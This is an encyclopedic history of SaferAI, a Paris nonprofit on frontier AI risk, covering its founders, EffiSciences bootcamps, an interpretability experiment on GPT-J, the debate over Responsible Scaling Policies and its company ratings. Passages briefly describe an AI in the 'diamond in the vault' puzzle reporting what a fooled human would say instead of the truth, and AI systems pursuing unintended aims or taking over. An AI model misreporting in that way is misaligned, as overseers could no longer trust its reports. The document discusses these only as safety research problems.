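# SaferAI: the founding and history of a French AI risk nonprofit

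## Siméon Campos and the French AI safety community before SaferAI

SaferAI is a nonprofit in Paris that works on the risks of the most capable AI systems. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about European rules for AI developers, its founder Siméon Campos (2025) said that it focuses on risk management and advises governments, companies and public AI safety institutes. As in aviation or nuclear power, risk management means working out what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how bad it would be, and reducing any risk that exceeds the level someone has declared acceptable.

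SaferAI grew out of a circle of French students who had started to worry about frontier AI around 2022. The term refers to the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and to the companies that build them. In 2022 it mostly meant large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. The students feared that later systems would match or exceed people at most intellectual work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and that this could lead to a catastrophe. They worried that someone might use such a system to make a weapon, or that the system might pursue aims its developers never intended and nobody would be able to stop it. Research on getting a system to pursue the intended aims is called alignment. SaferAI's first idea was auditing, in which someone outside the company examines a model or its developer.

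Recruitment came before audits. *Building the field of AI safety*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines field-building as work that grows, shapes or otherwise improves AI safety as an intellectual community. This includes courses, camps and talks for people who might later work on the problem. The argument for field-building was that few people worked on AI safety. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from the period, put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at about 300, "counting generously", against perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning. By the same essay's count, about seven of the 400 people at OpenAI worked on its scalable alignment team. These figures are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the field not to be small compared with machine learning.

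### Campos and language models

Campos first used language models to build products. He worked for a year on a language-model startup in 2021, according to *Siméon Campos*, a short biography from the Foresight Institute. Afterwards he wrote two posts about the new version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, one on its capabilities and one on whether it was "a good rationalist". Commenting as simeon_c on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI, he told readers that the largest model would cost a heavy user less than five or ten dollars a month and that a smaller one was enough for easy work. When a reader tried and failed to get forecasts from GPT-3, Campos thought this was to be expected without further training on forecasting.

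Campos also worked on a well-known alignment puzzle of the time, in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI may have information showing that a thief has taken the diamond, but because it has learned to predict human judgements, it answers as a person watching the cameras would and repeats that person's mistake. He proposed training the AI on the judgements of many people, labelled with how much each person knew and how quickly they could take in information. It would then predict what a benevolent person with the AI's own knowledge and speed would say. When he posted the idea, he recognised that for this last step no human example came anywhere near the AI's abilities. He suggested filling the gap with data from narrow programs that beat people at single tasks, and after an exchange with a reader he conceded that this approach probably had limits too.

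### EffiSciences

In January 2022 Campos and others founded EffiSciences, a French nonprofit that tries to direct scientific research towards the most pressing problems of the century. It chose to focus on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. Another co-founder, Jérémy Andréoletti, was a doctoral student in computational biology at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, where he had also helped to start an effective altruism group. He worked on a report and a seminar about how French research could take on missions of public importance, while Campos worked on training. A later OECD profile, *Siméon Campos*, credits Campos with building courses and programmes that went on to train hundreds of people in France and elsewhere in Europe. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who became head of AI at EffiSciences, led the teaching.

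Dana, Ségerie and Berthet (2023), in *Introducing EffiSciences’ AI Safety Unit*, published an account of the first year that June, with help from Campos, Andréoletti and others. By then EffiSciences had four employees and about 20 volunteers, and it counted 700 students reached. The breakdown by programme looked like this:

| Programme | Events | Students | Result, by EffiSciences' count |
|---|---|---|---|
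| ML4Good, a ten-day bootcamp | 2 | 36 | 16 highly involved |
| Turing Seminar, a university course for credit | 3 | 40 | 5 looking for further training, 2 to teach it the next year |
| Training days, the seminar in a single day | 3 | 45 | – |
| EffiSciences' own hackathons | 2 | 150 | 3 highly involved |
| Hackathons with the group Apart Research | 4 | – | 3 prizes |
| Talks | – | 250 | about 10 still in contact |
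| Lovelace study groups | 4 | 20 | "did not work well" |

The attendances in the table add up to 541, and some students must be counted twice, since most study group members had already attended a bootcamp. So the 700 presumably includes people from the Apart hackathons or from events not listed in the table.

ML4Good (Machine Learning for Good), a bootcamp held at a lodge in the countryside, was the success. It had two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees. For the first days, they spent about seven hours a day on code. They started with the basics of PyTorch, a standard programming library, and went on to build a transformer, the type of network behind language models, from scratch. They then covered reinforcement learning and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network). In the evenings there were talks and reading on AI safety, and the camp ended with small projects. The organisers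 had borrowed much of this from MLAB, a longer and more expensive bootcamp. They made theirs shorter because they believed that most of the value lay in getting people started, and that trainees could learn the rest later through study groups and hackathons.

A place at a camp cost about €900, so the two camps cost around €32,000, or €2,000 for each person who became highly involved. The hackathons cost about €12,000, and three people became highly involved through them, at €4,000 each. Dana and colleagues said they had spent too much time and money on the hackathons.

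Carolina Oliveira, then on the staff of ML4Good, told the interviewer Gergő Gaspar that the founder had also tried hackathons, talks and online courses, but that the bootcamp had brought the most full-time recruits into the field for the money. By then ML4Good ran 12 camps a year at an average of €30,000 for about 20 people, or €1,500 a head. Oliveira thought the early camps had probably cost more. The 2023 figure suggests they cost less, unless it leaves out teachers' pay, which she included in the largest expense, staff. In 2026 ML4Good was still advertising camps, with four in Europe that summer. They now lasted eight days, with one track for technical work and another for governance and strategy.

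### What the "counterfactual full-time equivalent" measures

EffiSciences compared its programmes using a single number, the "counterfactual full-time equivalent". For each person who had become highly engaged, the organisers estimated how much of a full-time job that person would put into AI safety in the coming months, then subtracted what the person would have done anyway. If a student will work half-time on AI safety after a camp, and would have worked one day a week without it, the camp is credited with 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 of a full-time person. A programme's score is the sum of these differences, and dividing it by the number of events gives the score per event. The two ML4Good camps scored 7.4 in total, or 3.7 each. At €900 a place, this comes to roughly €4,400 per additional full-time person, which would be very cheap if the estimate were right.

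For all programmes together, Dana and colleagues counted 43 highly engaged people whose time added up to 23 full-time equivalents.

There are several reasons not to rely on these figures. They are forecasts of what people would do in the following months, made by organisers who said at the end of the same post that they were raising money. "Highly engaged" includes policy jobs and research internships, but also writing blog posts and studying. The table of scores also has a line for the founding of the AI safety unit, with its founders and volunteers, so the 43 seem to include some of the people who did the count. Elsewhere the post gives a figure of 30 students, out of the 700, who were turning their careers towards AI safety. It is also unclear whether the 23 is the additional time or all the time these people spent.

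The hardest part of estimating the camp's impact is subtracting what students would have done without it. Nobody can observe that, and EffiSciences had no comparison group. In its post advising other field-builders, EffiSciences argues that most of the impact comes from a very small number of people who can be recognised in advance because they are exceptionally bright or motivated. These people are also the most likely to have found their way into AI safety on their own, which makes the camp's effect even harder to estimate. ML4Good later chose about 20 participants from some 40 people it interviewed, mainly for their motivation and plans. Following up with the 20 or so it turned away would give at least a rough idea of what the camp adds.

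The organisers' total may be too low in some respects, because it leaves out camps that other groups ran with their help in Switzerland and Germany and gives no credit for the standing that an accredited course brings at a university. The organisers also reported failures. The remote study groups soon stopped meeting, and the seminar reached the best AI students in France but engaged few of them. This openness makes the ranking of the programmes fairly believable, since the organisers had no obvious reason to favour bootcamps over hackathons, but the total is much less trustworthy.

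### What Campos thought in late 2022

Many of the seminar's students wanted an internship in France, but there were hardly any in AI safety. Commenting as simeon_c, Campos also mentioned at least two talented people who had tried to enter the field and found no opening, including one of the top machine learning students in the country. He thought such a person might well work on alignment if there were more money and positions. A camp can't do much about the shortage of jobs, so somebody has to create organisations that hire.

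He also thought that there was little time. In December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, *AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, 2022) compared a world in which AGI arrives before 2030 with one in which it arrives later. If it came early, he thought there was an 85% chance that an organisation already trying to build AGI would be the one to succeed, and a 60% chance that few organisations would still control the supply of computing power. He put the chance that national governments would have no strong positive effect at 70%. He set a high bar for a strong effect, giving the example of forcing companies to keep their best models cut off from the outside world during training.

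He concluded in the comments that too many people in AI governance were working on national policy and too few on corporate governance, meaning how AI companies run themselves and decide what is safe. He argued that fewer than 15 companies mattered and that some of their staff already took the danger seriously. Short timelines also changed whom to recruit, in his view, favoring senior researchers and young people with enough drive to contribute within a few years.

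A reader objected that nobody should plan around a single date, because the probability of AGI arriving is spread over many years and a gamble that works only if it comes early may do harm if it comes late. Campos agreed in the case of large funders, and wanted them to fund work that would matter only on long timelines. He thought that planning for many dates was too demanding for a single person or a small organisation, and that they should choose a year by which to have solved their part of the problem. He also thought that funders were too cautious about good but imperfect projects, because waiting two years for better founders makes sense only if there are two years to spare. Someone with this view might well start an organisation quickly and correct its course later.

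The percentages drew criticism. Those attached to strategies expressed only how confident Campos was that a strategy was more promising on one timeline than on the other. He admitted to a critic that such numbers can seem too serious when they aren't real predictions, but he preferred them to no numbers because they made it easier to disagree.

Campos was also wary of telling the general public about the danger. It is hard to explain why AGI would be dangerous without explaining why it would be powerful, and he expected governments to focus on the power. He thought even France could put $50 billion into AGI and considerably speed up its arrival. He also feared that countries would conclude that China was building bad AGI and that they should build a safe one first. The person he was arguing with, who was writing a book on the subject, replied that the secret had been out for a long time.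 Campos answered that very few people at an AI industry summit two months earlier had even heard of GPT-3. He meant his advice for a period when governments knew little about AGI, which soon ended with the release of ChatGPT. His OECD profile lists TIME, Euractiv and Le Monde among the outlets that have featured him.

Campos worried about AI but did not oppose it. In a later interview, Foresight Institute's *Governing AI for Good*, he said that safe AGI could prevent a catastrophe. When asked about his working hours, he said about 84 a week and gave "I want that we don't die" as his first reason.

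### Who would do governance

EffiSciences' June 2023 plan had four stages: exposure to the problem, technical training, research and alignment. So far it had worked mostly on the first two. Dana and colleagues wrote that, to stay focused, they would concentrate on research for now and leave the last stages to other organisations, especially the work of pushing for specific governance measures. They were also trying to win AI safety the kind of academic approval that AI ethics already had in France, and may have thought that lobbying for particular rules would make universities less welcoming.

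In the same post, EffiSciences announced that it would put more resources into AI governance. Its examples were training days on governance, policy research on computing power, forecasts of AI progress and thinking about safety benchmarks. It left the work of pressing companies or governments to adopt specific measures to others, and SaferAI was one obvious candidate.

The division did not last long. In March 2024 members of the same circle created CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, with Ségerie as executive director. It took over the university courses and the bootcamp work, and planned a separate organisation to run ML4Good. Within its first year CeSIA had eight employees and was also working on governance. It held round tables with the AI company Mistral and French regulators, and contributed to drafting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Campos was one of its advisers.

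Tom David, who had helped with the 2023 EffiSciences post, co-founded and runs the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, according to his profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The lab studies how people might lose control of frontier models, how to verify that models are safe, and what could bring countries to cooperate on these issues. Andréoletti became its head of research. David also co-founded PRISM Eval, which evaluates the safety of frontier models, the work closest to what SaferAI first set out to do.

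## From auditing models to managing risk, 2022–2023

SaferAI existed at least as a project by October 2022, when an interview with Campos discussed it. In a footnote to an early research post, a contributor signing as "Fabien at SaferAI" described a "young organization" that wanted to audit the most generally capable models. The post cites research from 2022 and probably dates from that December. But Adam Gleave, who later funded SaferAI through the grants site Manifund, dated its start to 2023.

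Both dates can be right. In France, people can form an association and work under its name for months before declaring it, and it becomes a legal person only once the state publishes the declaration. If SaferAI took this form, as most French nonprofits do, 2023 may be the year it registered. Gleave may also have meant the year regular work began, since he called SaferAI a nonprofit without giving its legal form or registration date. Late 2022 is a fair date for SaferAI's first activity, but the date of its legal creation remains uncertain.

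### Looking for a concept inside a model

Asking a model questions and grading its answers may not be enough to audit it if it has learned to give the answers people expect, which was the difficulty in the puzzle of the diamond and the vault. It would help to see which information inside the model drives its output. SaferAI's first technical work tried to do this for a simple concept, gender, in GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters.

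Campos suggested directions for the work and Fabien did it. Fabien is probably Fabien Roger, a co-author of SaferAI's later paper *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). According to a note in that paper, Roger worked on it while at the AI safety group Redwood Research.

GPT-J has 28 layers. Between one layer and the next, the model's state at each word is a list of 4,096 numbers, its activations, which one can picture as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Any direction in that space splits the point into two parts: how far it lies along the direction, and everything else. Fabien wanted to know whether there was a direction along which the model stored gender and nothing but gender. His test used the sentences "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is":

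1. Run both sentences through the model up to a chosen layer.
2. Split the activations of each sentence into the part along the direction and the rest.
3. Add the part along the direction from the "her" sentence to the rest from the "his" sentence.
4. Run the remaining layers on this mixture and look at the predicted next word.

If the direction captures gender, the model should now continue as though the sentence had contained "her", and "pink" should become more likely. Fabien scored the swap by how much of the gap it closed:

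success = (log P_mixed − log P_his) / (log P_her − log P_his)

Here P is the probability of "pink". Suppose the model gives "pink" a probability of 8% after "her" and 2% after "his". A swap that raises the probability from 2% to 4% scores 0.5, because 4% is halfway between 2% and 8% on a logarithmic scale. A perfect swap, which raises it to 8%, scores 1.

This score can also be used to find the direction. It changes smoothly as the direction turns, so gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, can start from any direction and keep adjusting it to make the swap work better. For the search, Fabien compared the probabilities of all possible next words instead of only "pink". He measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, computing it in both directions and adding the results. He named the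 method Causal Direction Extraction.

The usual approach at the time was to train a probe, a small classifier that tells "her" sentences from "his" sentences by their activations. The probe's direction did badly in the swap test. The information a classifier uses to tell two sentences apart may not be what the network uses to choose the next word. A rival method, RLACE, did much better. It looks for a direction whose removal stops such classifiers from telling the two groups apart. Causal Direction Extraction did slightly better still and took about 15 minutes on one data-centre chip, while RLACE usually took a few hours. Both methods had learned from simple English sentences like "She took her", but their directions also worked on harder sentences and, to some extent, on French ones.

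The method didn't work well for the American political left and right, perhaps because Fabien had written too few examples. He also looked for a direction that showed whether the model had just read five true statements or five false ones, which would matter much more to an auditor than gender. The search "somewhat worked" in GPT-J and worked less well in the smaller GPT-2, though Fabien warned that the direction might reflect some pattern in the wrong words rather than falsehood itself.

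The test would also give a perfect score to a direction that carried gender together with a lot of other information, so Fabien had to check separately whether the swap disturbed unrelated subjects. At one layer, removing RLACE's direction did slightly more damage to them than removing his own. When a reader asked about this, he replied that RLACE's results varied from run to run and that this one might just have been bad luck, and he promised to play down the comparison. In later runs on other models, he found that subtracting one group's average activations from the other's worked nearly as well as RLACE and took almost no computation.

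Fabien later added a note that he was less excited about his method. He had tried it on ordinary web text after using a program to swap the pronouns and names, and it worked much less well there, though the simple difference of averages still worked reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also did not consistently reduce gender bias on standard tests. The web text result is the bigger problem for auditing, because an auditor cannot write by hand every sentence a model will process in use. The post holds up well as research, since Fabien published the limits along with the results, but the method was far from a tool for auditing a frontier model.

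### Writing for policymakers

In 2023 Campos and some colleagues started a newsletter on AI governance, mostly for policymakers. *Navigating AI Risks (NAIR) #1* discussed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest language models. It compared the pause with a complete shutdown and with a conditional slowdown, which would last as long as there were safety failures and high risks for society. It listed the main difficulties as coordination and the possibility that China could benefit. The conditional slowdown is the closest of these proposals to Campos's later work, because it requires someone to decide when the risk is low enough to proceed.

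A few months earlier he had warned against explaining AGI to the general public, but Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter *Navigating AI Risks* now listed its readers as policymakers, "tech buffs, and engaged citizens". The newsletter later became the SaferAI Roundup, for which a language model summarised research papers and people lightly edited the summaries. The editors stopped it after finding that readers got little out of it.

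On 5 July 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that runs a forum on AI policy, published Campos's article *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*. According to the summary in his OECD profile, developing frontier AI called for "unprecedented safety measures". The article's title referred to risk management, while Fabien's earlier footnote had mentioned only auditing.

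### The risk management cycle

An audit can show what a model can do, but judging whether that is too dangerous requires deciding how much danger is acceptable. Risk management includes that decision. The following table shows the risk management cycle for the theft of a model, using invented numbers.

| Step | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Lists the ways in which harm could come about | A foreign state steals the model |
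| Analyse | Estimates how likely and how bad each one is | 10% chance of theft × 5% chance of a catastrophe afterwards = 0.5% |
| Compare | Sets the estimate against its risk tolerance | With a tolerance of 0.01%, the risk is 50 times too high |
| Mitigate | Reduces the risk or gives up the activity | Better security, or no training of the model |
| Repeat | Starts again when the model or the evidence changes | A new estimate after an attempted break-in |

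The company has to fix its tolerance before it knows the estimate. Otherwise it can call whatever risk it finds acceptable.

### The critique of Responsible Scaling Policies

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The idea came from work by ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities. ARC Evals' *Responsible scaling practices* defines such a policy as one that states what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its present safeguards, and when it would be too dangerous to deploy or scale up further until those safeguards improve. Anthropic's version sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), with stricter safeguards at each level.

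Campos published a critique that autumn and defended it at length on LessWrong as simeon_c. His argument was roughly this:

1. A company that does something dangerous should state how much risk it accepts and estimate whether it stays below that level.
2. Responsible Scaling Policies tie safeguards to capabilities without estimating the risk that remains when the safeguards are in place.
3. Their name and presentation still suggest that the remaining risk is acceptable.
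4. Policymakers rarely return to a policy that looks good enough, so a weak framework can last for years.
5. The policies should therefore have a different name, admit that they are insufficient and point to what safety would really require.

Anthropic had called accidental risks speculative and unlikely without giving an estimate, and Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in a thousand. He asked a defender of the policies how likely China, Russia, Iran or North Korea was to steal an ASL-3 model protected by ASL-3 security, and how likely a catastrophe would then be. Several experts had told him that models at this level carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, and if so, he thought the honest name would be "catastrophic scaling". The 1% is hearsay, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because a reader of the policy could not tell whether the company was accepting a risk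 of 1% or a thousandth of that.

Campos also found a gap in Anthropic's wording. The company had said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models if its safety procedures fell behind. Read literally, the "and/or" would let the company delay a release while it kept training stronger models internally. Campos asked for the wording to be corrected if it was a mistake.

One reader objected that nobody knew how to measure these risks, and that a wrong number could be worse than a vague statement because people would trust it. Campos accepted much of this. He expected the first estimates to be overconfident, as he thought early estimates for nuclear reactors had been, and he agreed that nobody could yet put an upper limit on the risk. He proposed combining AI experts with forecasters and risk management specialists, including their uncertainty in the estimates, and checking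 the numbers against detailed scenarios. He also thought that scaling fully general language models by more than ten-thousand-fold would be too risky.

The reader was right about measurement, but that does not justify the policies. A company that cannot put a limit on the risk can at least say so, and it can state how much risk it would accept without having a reliable estimate.

### The defence

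Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, made the case for such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and that a company can write that condition into its policy. He added that companies accept strict limits on future models more easily than on those they are selling now. Early successes would give the people behind them more influence, and once most companies had made voluntary commitments, governments could easily impose them on the rest.

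Hubinger did not think the safety problem was solved. He wanted the policies to state openly that nobody yet knew which tests could show that a model capable of taking over was safe, and to leave that part blank for now. Paul Christiano, who had helped to refine the idea, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that good policies could greatly reduce risk but were no substitute for regulation. The two sides were closer than the titles of their posts suggest. Campos would have accepted much the same admission. He told one reader he would much prefer a policy with a section saying "our current effort is insufficient", and asked Holden Karnofsky, another supporter, to put his own plain statement about wanting a pause at the top of ARC's page.

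They still disagreed about whether weak policies would improve. One reader suggested that companies could publish incomplete plans first and improve them in public. Campos replied that five people could produce a solid first version of a proper procedure in six months, and that stating a risk threshold was easier than developing a full test of a model. He didn't believe a framework would improve much within five years without accidents. He argued that aviation and nuclear safety had improved over decades, largely after disasters, and that the EU had left its irritating cookie banners alone for seven years. He conceded that such a general claim is hard to prove, and asked Hubinger for a counterexample.

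A commenter on Hubinger's post raised a related objection. A company that pauses until it believes things are safe faces the same competitive pressure to resume as it did to scale, so someone outside the company should make the decision. Hubinger wanted governments to make the policies mandatory eventually, but this would meet the objection only once they had done so.

Later events partly support each side. Other companies did follow Anthropic, as Hubinger had hoped. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts sixteen companies that promised in May 2024 to publish such policies, four more that joined them, and twelve that had published one. Campos was too pessimistic about the speed of change. In August 2025 he said that the EU's Code of Practice had largely improved on the risk management framework SaferAI had published earlier that year. This happened without an AI disaster.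 But the Code grew out of the EU's AI Act, and the proposed Act already covered risk management before Anthropic had a policy. Schuett's *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* analysed the relevant provision, Article 9, while the Act was still a proposal. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that voluntary policies improve by themselves.

Campos's claim that the companies should have started from existing standards has also held up fairly well, though in a milder form. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compared the two approaches and looked for ways to improve each by drawing on the other. Campos had been harsher, telling a reader that the policies got "the broad principles wrong".

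### Why the focus changed

Campos gave reasons for preferring risk management to Responsible Scaling Policies, but none of these documents explains why SaferAI moved away from auditing. The change was also gradual. Foresight Institute's *2024 Fellow Simeon Campos* still described SaferAI as building the infrastructure for both "auditing and risk management". Campos told a reader that the tests of dangerous capabilities were the one part of Responsible Scaling Policies he would keep, inside a larger risk management framework. On this view, auditing had become one step in managing risk. The next year, *Affirmative safety* (2024), which Campos co-wrote, went further and argued that developers of high-risk AI should have to present evidence that their activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds.

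The disappointing results of the gender experiment and the coming EU law may have played a part, but this is guesswork. There is better evidence that Campos had changed his mind about the companies. Around the release of ChatGPT, he had found corporate governance "more tractable" than government policy. By the autumn of 2023, he considered the labs "definitely not allies" on risk assessment, because an honest assessment would probably show that they should stop. He thought asking them kindly was "pretty doomed", and wanted ARC to gain bargaining power through policy or the threat of bad publicity. That would be a good reason to put less hope in audits, since an auditor usually needs a company's permission to look inside its model.

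## Staff, funding and the first company ratings, from 2024

Scoring companies on what they publish needs no such permission, and by the summer of 2024 SaferAI was developing ratings that worked this way. It also advertised for a Head of Policy, offering €50,000 to €65,000 a year to a French speaker who could deal with governments. The advert described the organisation as "still at an early stage". It has no year, but applications closed on 10 July and the new recruit was to help prepare for the AI summit that France held in February 2025, so it dates from 2024. By then the French parliament's office for science and technology had invited SaferAI to a hearing on AI and national security.

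### The staff

Most of the senior people who joined Campos had made their careers outside AI safety.

| Person | Role | Earlier work | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Papadatos | Managing director | Research on language models at UC Berkeley | By October 2024 |
| Chloé Touzet | Head of policy | Policy researcher at the OECD | Probably after July 2024 |
| James Gealy | Head of standards | Engineering in the aviation industry | Unclear |
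| Malcolm Murray | Head of research | Managing vice president at Gartner, a business research firm | September 2024 |
| Gábor Szórád | Head of product | Entrepreneur and manager of teams of over 8,000 people | Unclear |
| Cornelia Kutterer | Senior adviser | Senior director of EU government affairs at Microsoft | By July 2024 |

Two of these dates are inferences. Papadatos led the work on the first ratings, according to his OECD profile, *Henry Papadatos*. The ratings came out in October 2024. Touzet presumably got the advertised job. She had spent five years at the OECD, according to RUSI's *Chloe Touzet*, and her Oxford doctorate was about taxes that benefit people on low incomes.

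Murray knew the most about managing risk. The Org's *Malcolm Murray* lists him at Gartner from 2015 to 2023. He oversaw work on risk and audit there, then spent a year as an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, where he developed ways to assess the risks of frontier AI. Since 2014 he has also been a "superforecaster" for the company Good Judgment, its term for someone with an unusually good record of predictions. This background is useful because his work involves estimating the probability of events that have never happened.

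The exact size of the staff is unclear, but SaferAI had at least six people when it wrote its Manifund funding page, after Murray's arrival in September 2024, and probably eight or more a year or so later. The page lists six people with their jobs, including Campos, and Kutterer as an adviser, and mentions unnamed junior staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the ratings paper from December 2025 (Stelling, Murray and colleagues), has six authors from SaferAI. Three of them do not appear on the funding page, and Lily Stelling, the first author, had already left.

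### Where the money came from

The first large grant came from the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which organises the evaluation of grants for Tallinn and other donors, lists $325,800 for the "Campos Safer AI Project", including a first instalment of $144,800. The other instalment was therefore $181,000. The money came through Lightspeed Grants, a programme that ran alongside the fund's own round. EffiSciences received $10,000 from the same programme.

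Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a smaller sum for SaferAI than the year before, $95,000, including $25,000 awarded in advance. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $311,000. Of this, $111,000 was a matching pledge from Tallinn, who would add one dollar for every dollar SaferAI raised elsewhere by 31 December 2025. The other $200,000 did not depend on outside donations. The recommendations total $731,800 over the three years, though SaferAI may not have received all of it.

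The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators disagreed about SaferAI in 2025. In the fund's rounds, each evaluator states how valuable extra money would be to each applicant, and an algorithm uses those judgments to divide the budget. Of the $311,000 grant, $307,000 came from the three evaluators on a track concerned with freedom, while the six on the main track recommended nothing. The fund designed the process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, so the grant shows strong support from one or two evaluators rather than a consensus. According to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), it would have recommended $70,000 more for SaferAI if it had had another $5 million to distribute in total, and $240,000 more with another $15 million.

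In October 2024, Chow reported in TIME (*Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*) that SaferAI's main funders were Tallinn and Founders Pledge, a nonprofit through which entrepreneurs give to charity. SaferAI has not published a full list. It said on Manifund that it could not do so "for various reasons", that it had several institutional and private funders from the AI safety world, and that it might disclose more in private. This is a little awkward because SaferAI marks companies down for being vague. The missing list would matter most if a funder had a stake in a company SaferAI rates, which outsiders cannot rule out without seeing it.

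SaferAI asked for $300,000 on Manifund. It wanted to hire machine learning researchers to work on risk models with Murray, use its part-time senior staff and advisers more, and set up a pool of research assistants. It also wanted to start paying Campos, its executive director, who had drawn no salary from SaferAI and lived on other grants. The leadership thought it could use more than €2 million in all.

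### Gleave's assessment

Adam Gleave gave SaferAI most of the roughly $125,000 he had left to grant through Manifund. That was around a quarter of his total budget there. He reported no conflict of interest and knew Campos only from brief chats at conferences about twice a year.

Gleave thought SaferAI had quickly become a reputable source on AI risk management and standards, and had built good connections with policy people who could use its work. He worried about management, because the organisation was growing fast under inexperienced leaders. The more experienced staff had mostly gained their experience in related fields such as aviation standards or labour policy, so SaferAI had all the skills it needed, but they were spread across different people and combining them would take a lot of coordination. The leaders were also running standards work, ratings and direct policy advice at the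 same time. The work on each helped the others, but each took up management time.

Gleave's page listed the risk that much of SaferAI's work might have no effect, even if done well, because AI companies were lobbying against the safety standards that civil society groups proposed. He said SaferAI met his standard for this kind of work, but he hadn't searched widely and didn't claim it was the best project in the field.

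SaferAI responded that it would explore a narrower focus over the following six months. There is little sign that it dropped any kind of work. The ratings grew from six companies to twelve and gained a new part on governance. Gealy continued with standards, Murray's team built models of cyberattack risk, and SaferAI helped the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 write its safety framework. Gleave's concern was the number of activities that a small leadership team had to coordinate, so it would still apply even if all of this work could be seen as part of a single subject, risk management.

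In the autumn of 2025 SaferAI tried to strengthen its management by advertising for a chief operating officer in Paris or London. The duties in the data.org listing, *Chief Operating Officer*, include raising money, running recruitment, coordinating work across teams and reviewing major publications. The officer would also challenge the executive director's plans. That is a reasonable answer to Gleave, though it differs from the one SaferAI had given him.

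### The first ratings

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024, scoring six companies from 0, for no risk management, to 5, with anything above 4 counting as strong. The researchers read what the companies had made public. TIME first reported that SaferAI had tested the models for flaws itself, then corrected the article because SaferAI had only assessed the companies' own procedures for such tests.

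The scores covered three subjects. The first was whether a company had identified the ways its models could cause harm, including previously unknown ones. The second was its risk tolerance and whether it had translated that into limits people could check. The third was mitigation, meaning the safeguards and the evidence that they would work.

*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's post about the ratings, calls risk tolerance the most important part and argues that companies have one whether they admit it or not. Suppose two people disagree about whether a dangerous model's safeguards are good enough. One thinks the model could cause a million deaths. The other puts the chance of that at 5% and accepts it because they think holding back the technology would be at least as risky. They now disagree about how much risk to accept, which no test of the model can settle. A company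 that declares its safeguards sufficient has therefore already chosen a tolerance.

The remedy in the post is to state risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, then use estimates of how an accident or attack would unfold to derive levels of model ability and the protection required at each. None of the six companies had published a risk tolerance of this kind, and this was their weakest area.

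Anthropic came first with 2.2 out of 5, which SaferAI called "moderate", while xAI, Elon Musk's company, scored 0. Campos told Chow that xAI had published almost nothing on the subject and that he hoped it would publish more within six months. He presented the ratings as a stopgap until governments did the assessments themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, endorsed them, arguing that companies should not "grade their own homework".

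### How the present method works

The second edition, in July 2025, replaced the 0–5 scale with percentages and added a fourth subject, governance, which covers who decides, who checks and what the company tells outsiders. SaferAI had left governance out of the first edition for fear of counting it twice, since good governance should already improve everything else. SaferAI also stopped giving credit for research papers and reports on individual models, and now scores only the companies' frontier safety frameworks, the general name for policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It now calls the ratings a tracker.

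The raters score each company's framework on 65 criteria, choosing 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% for each. A score of 0 means that the framework does not mention the subject, and 100% means that it could hardly be better. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring, one of them for governance only, and two others checked it. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, Stelling and colleagues publish the score, their reasons, quotations from the framework and a suggestion for improvement.

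Anthropic's score for risk identification in July 2025 shows how the points combine. The numbers come from a scoring sheet, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which uses SaferAI's criteria:

1. Anthropic got 50% for covering the known risks and 10% for explaining why it left some out. These count equally, so its score for known risks was (50 + 10) / 2 = 30%.
2. It got 0% for looking for unknown risks.
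3. Its score for risk modelling, which means working out step by step how harm would come about, must have been about 40% to produce the total.
4. The weights are 40%, 20% and 40%, so risk identification came to 0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 40 = 28%.

Risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment (the safeguards) and governance each make up a quarter of the overall score. In the December paper, Anthropic scores 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these, in that order, for an overall score of 34%.

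Under these weights, a company could raise its score by writing a few good pages, without changing its models or their safeguards. If Anthropic had explained its exclusions perfectly, its score on that criterion would have risen from 10% to 100%, adding 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 90 = 4.5 points to its overall score.

### The scores

| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
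| Anthropic | 2.2 out of 5, "moderate" | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "weak" | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | "very weak" | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | "weak" | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0 out of 5 | 18% | 16% |
| Mistral | "very weak" | no framework | no framework |

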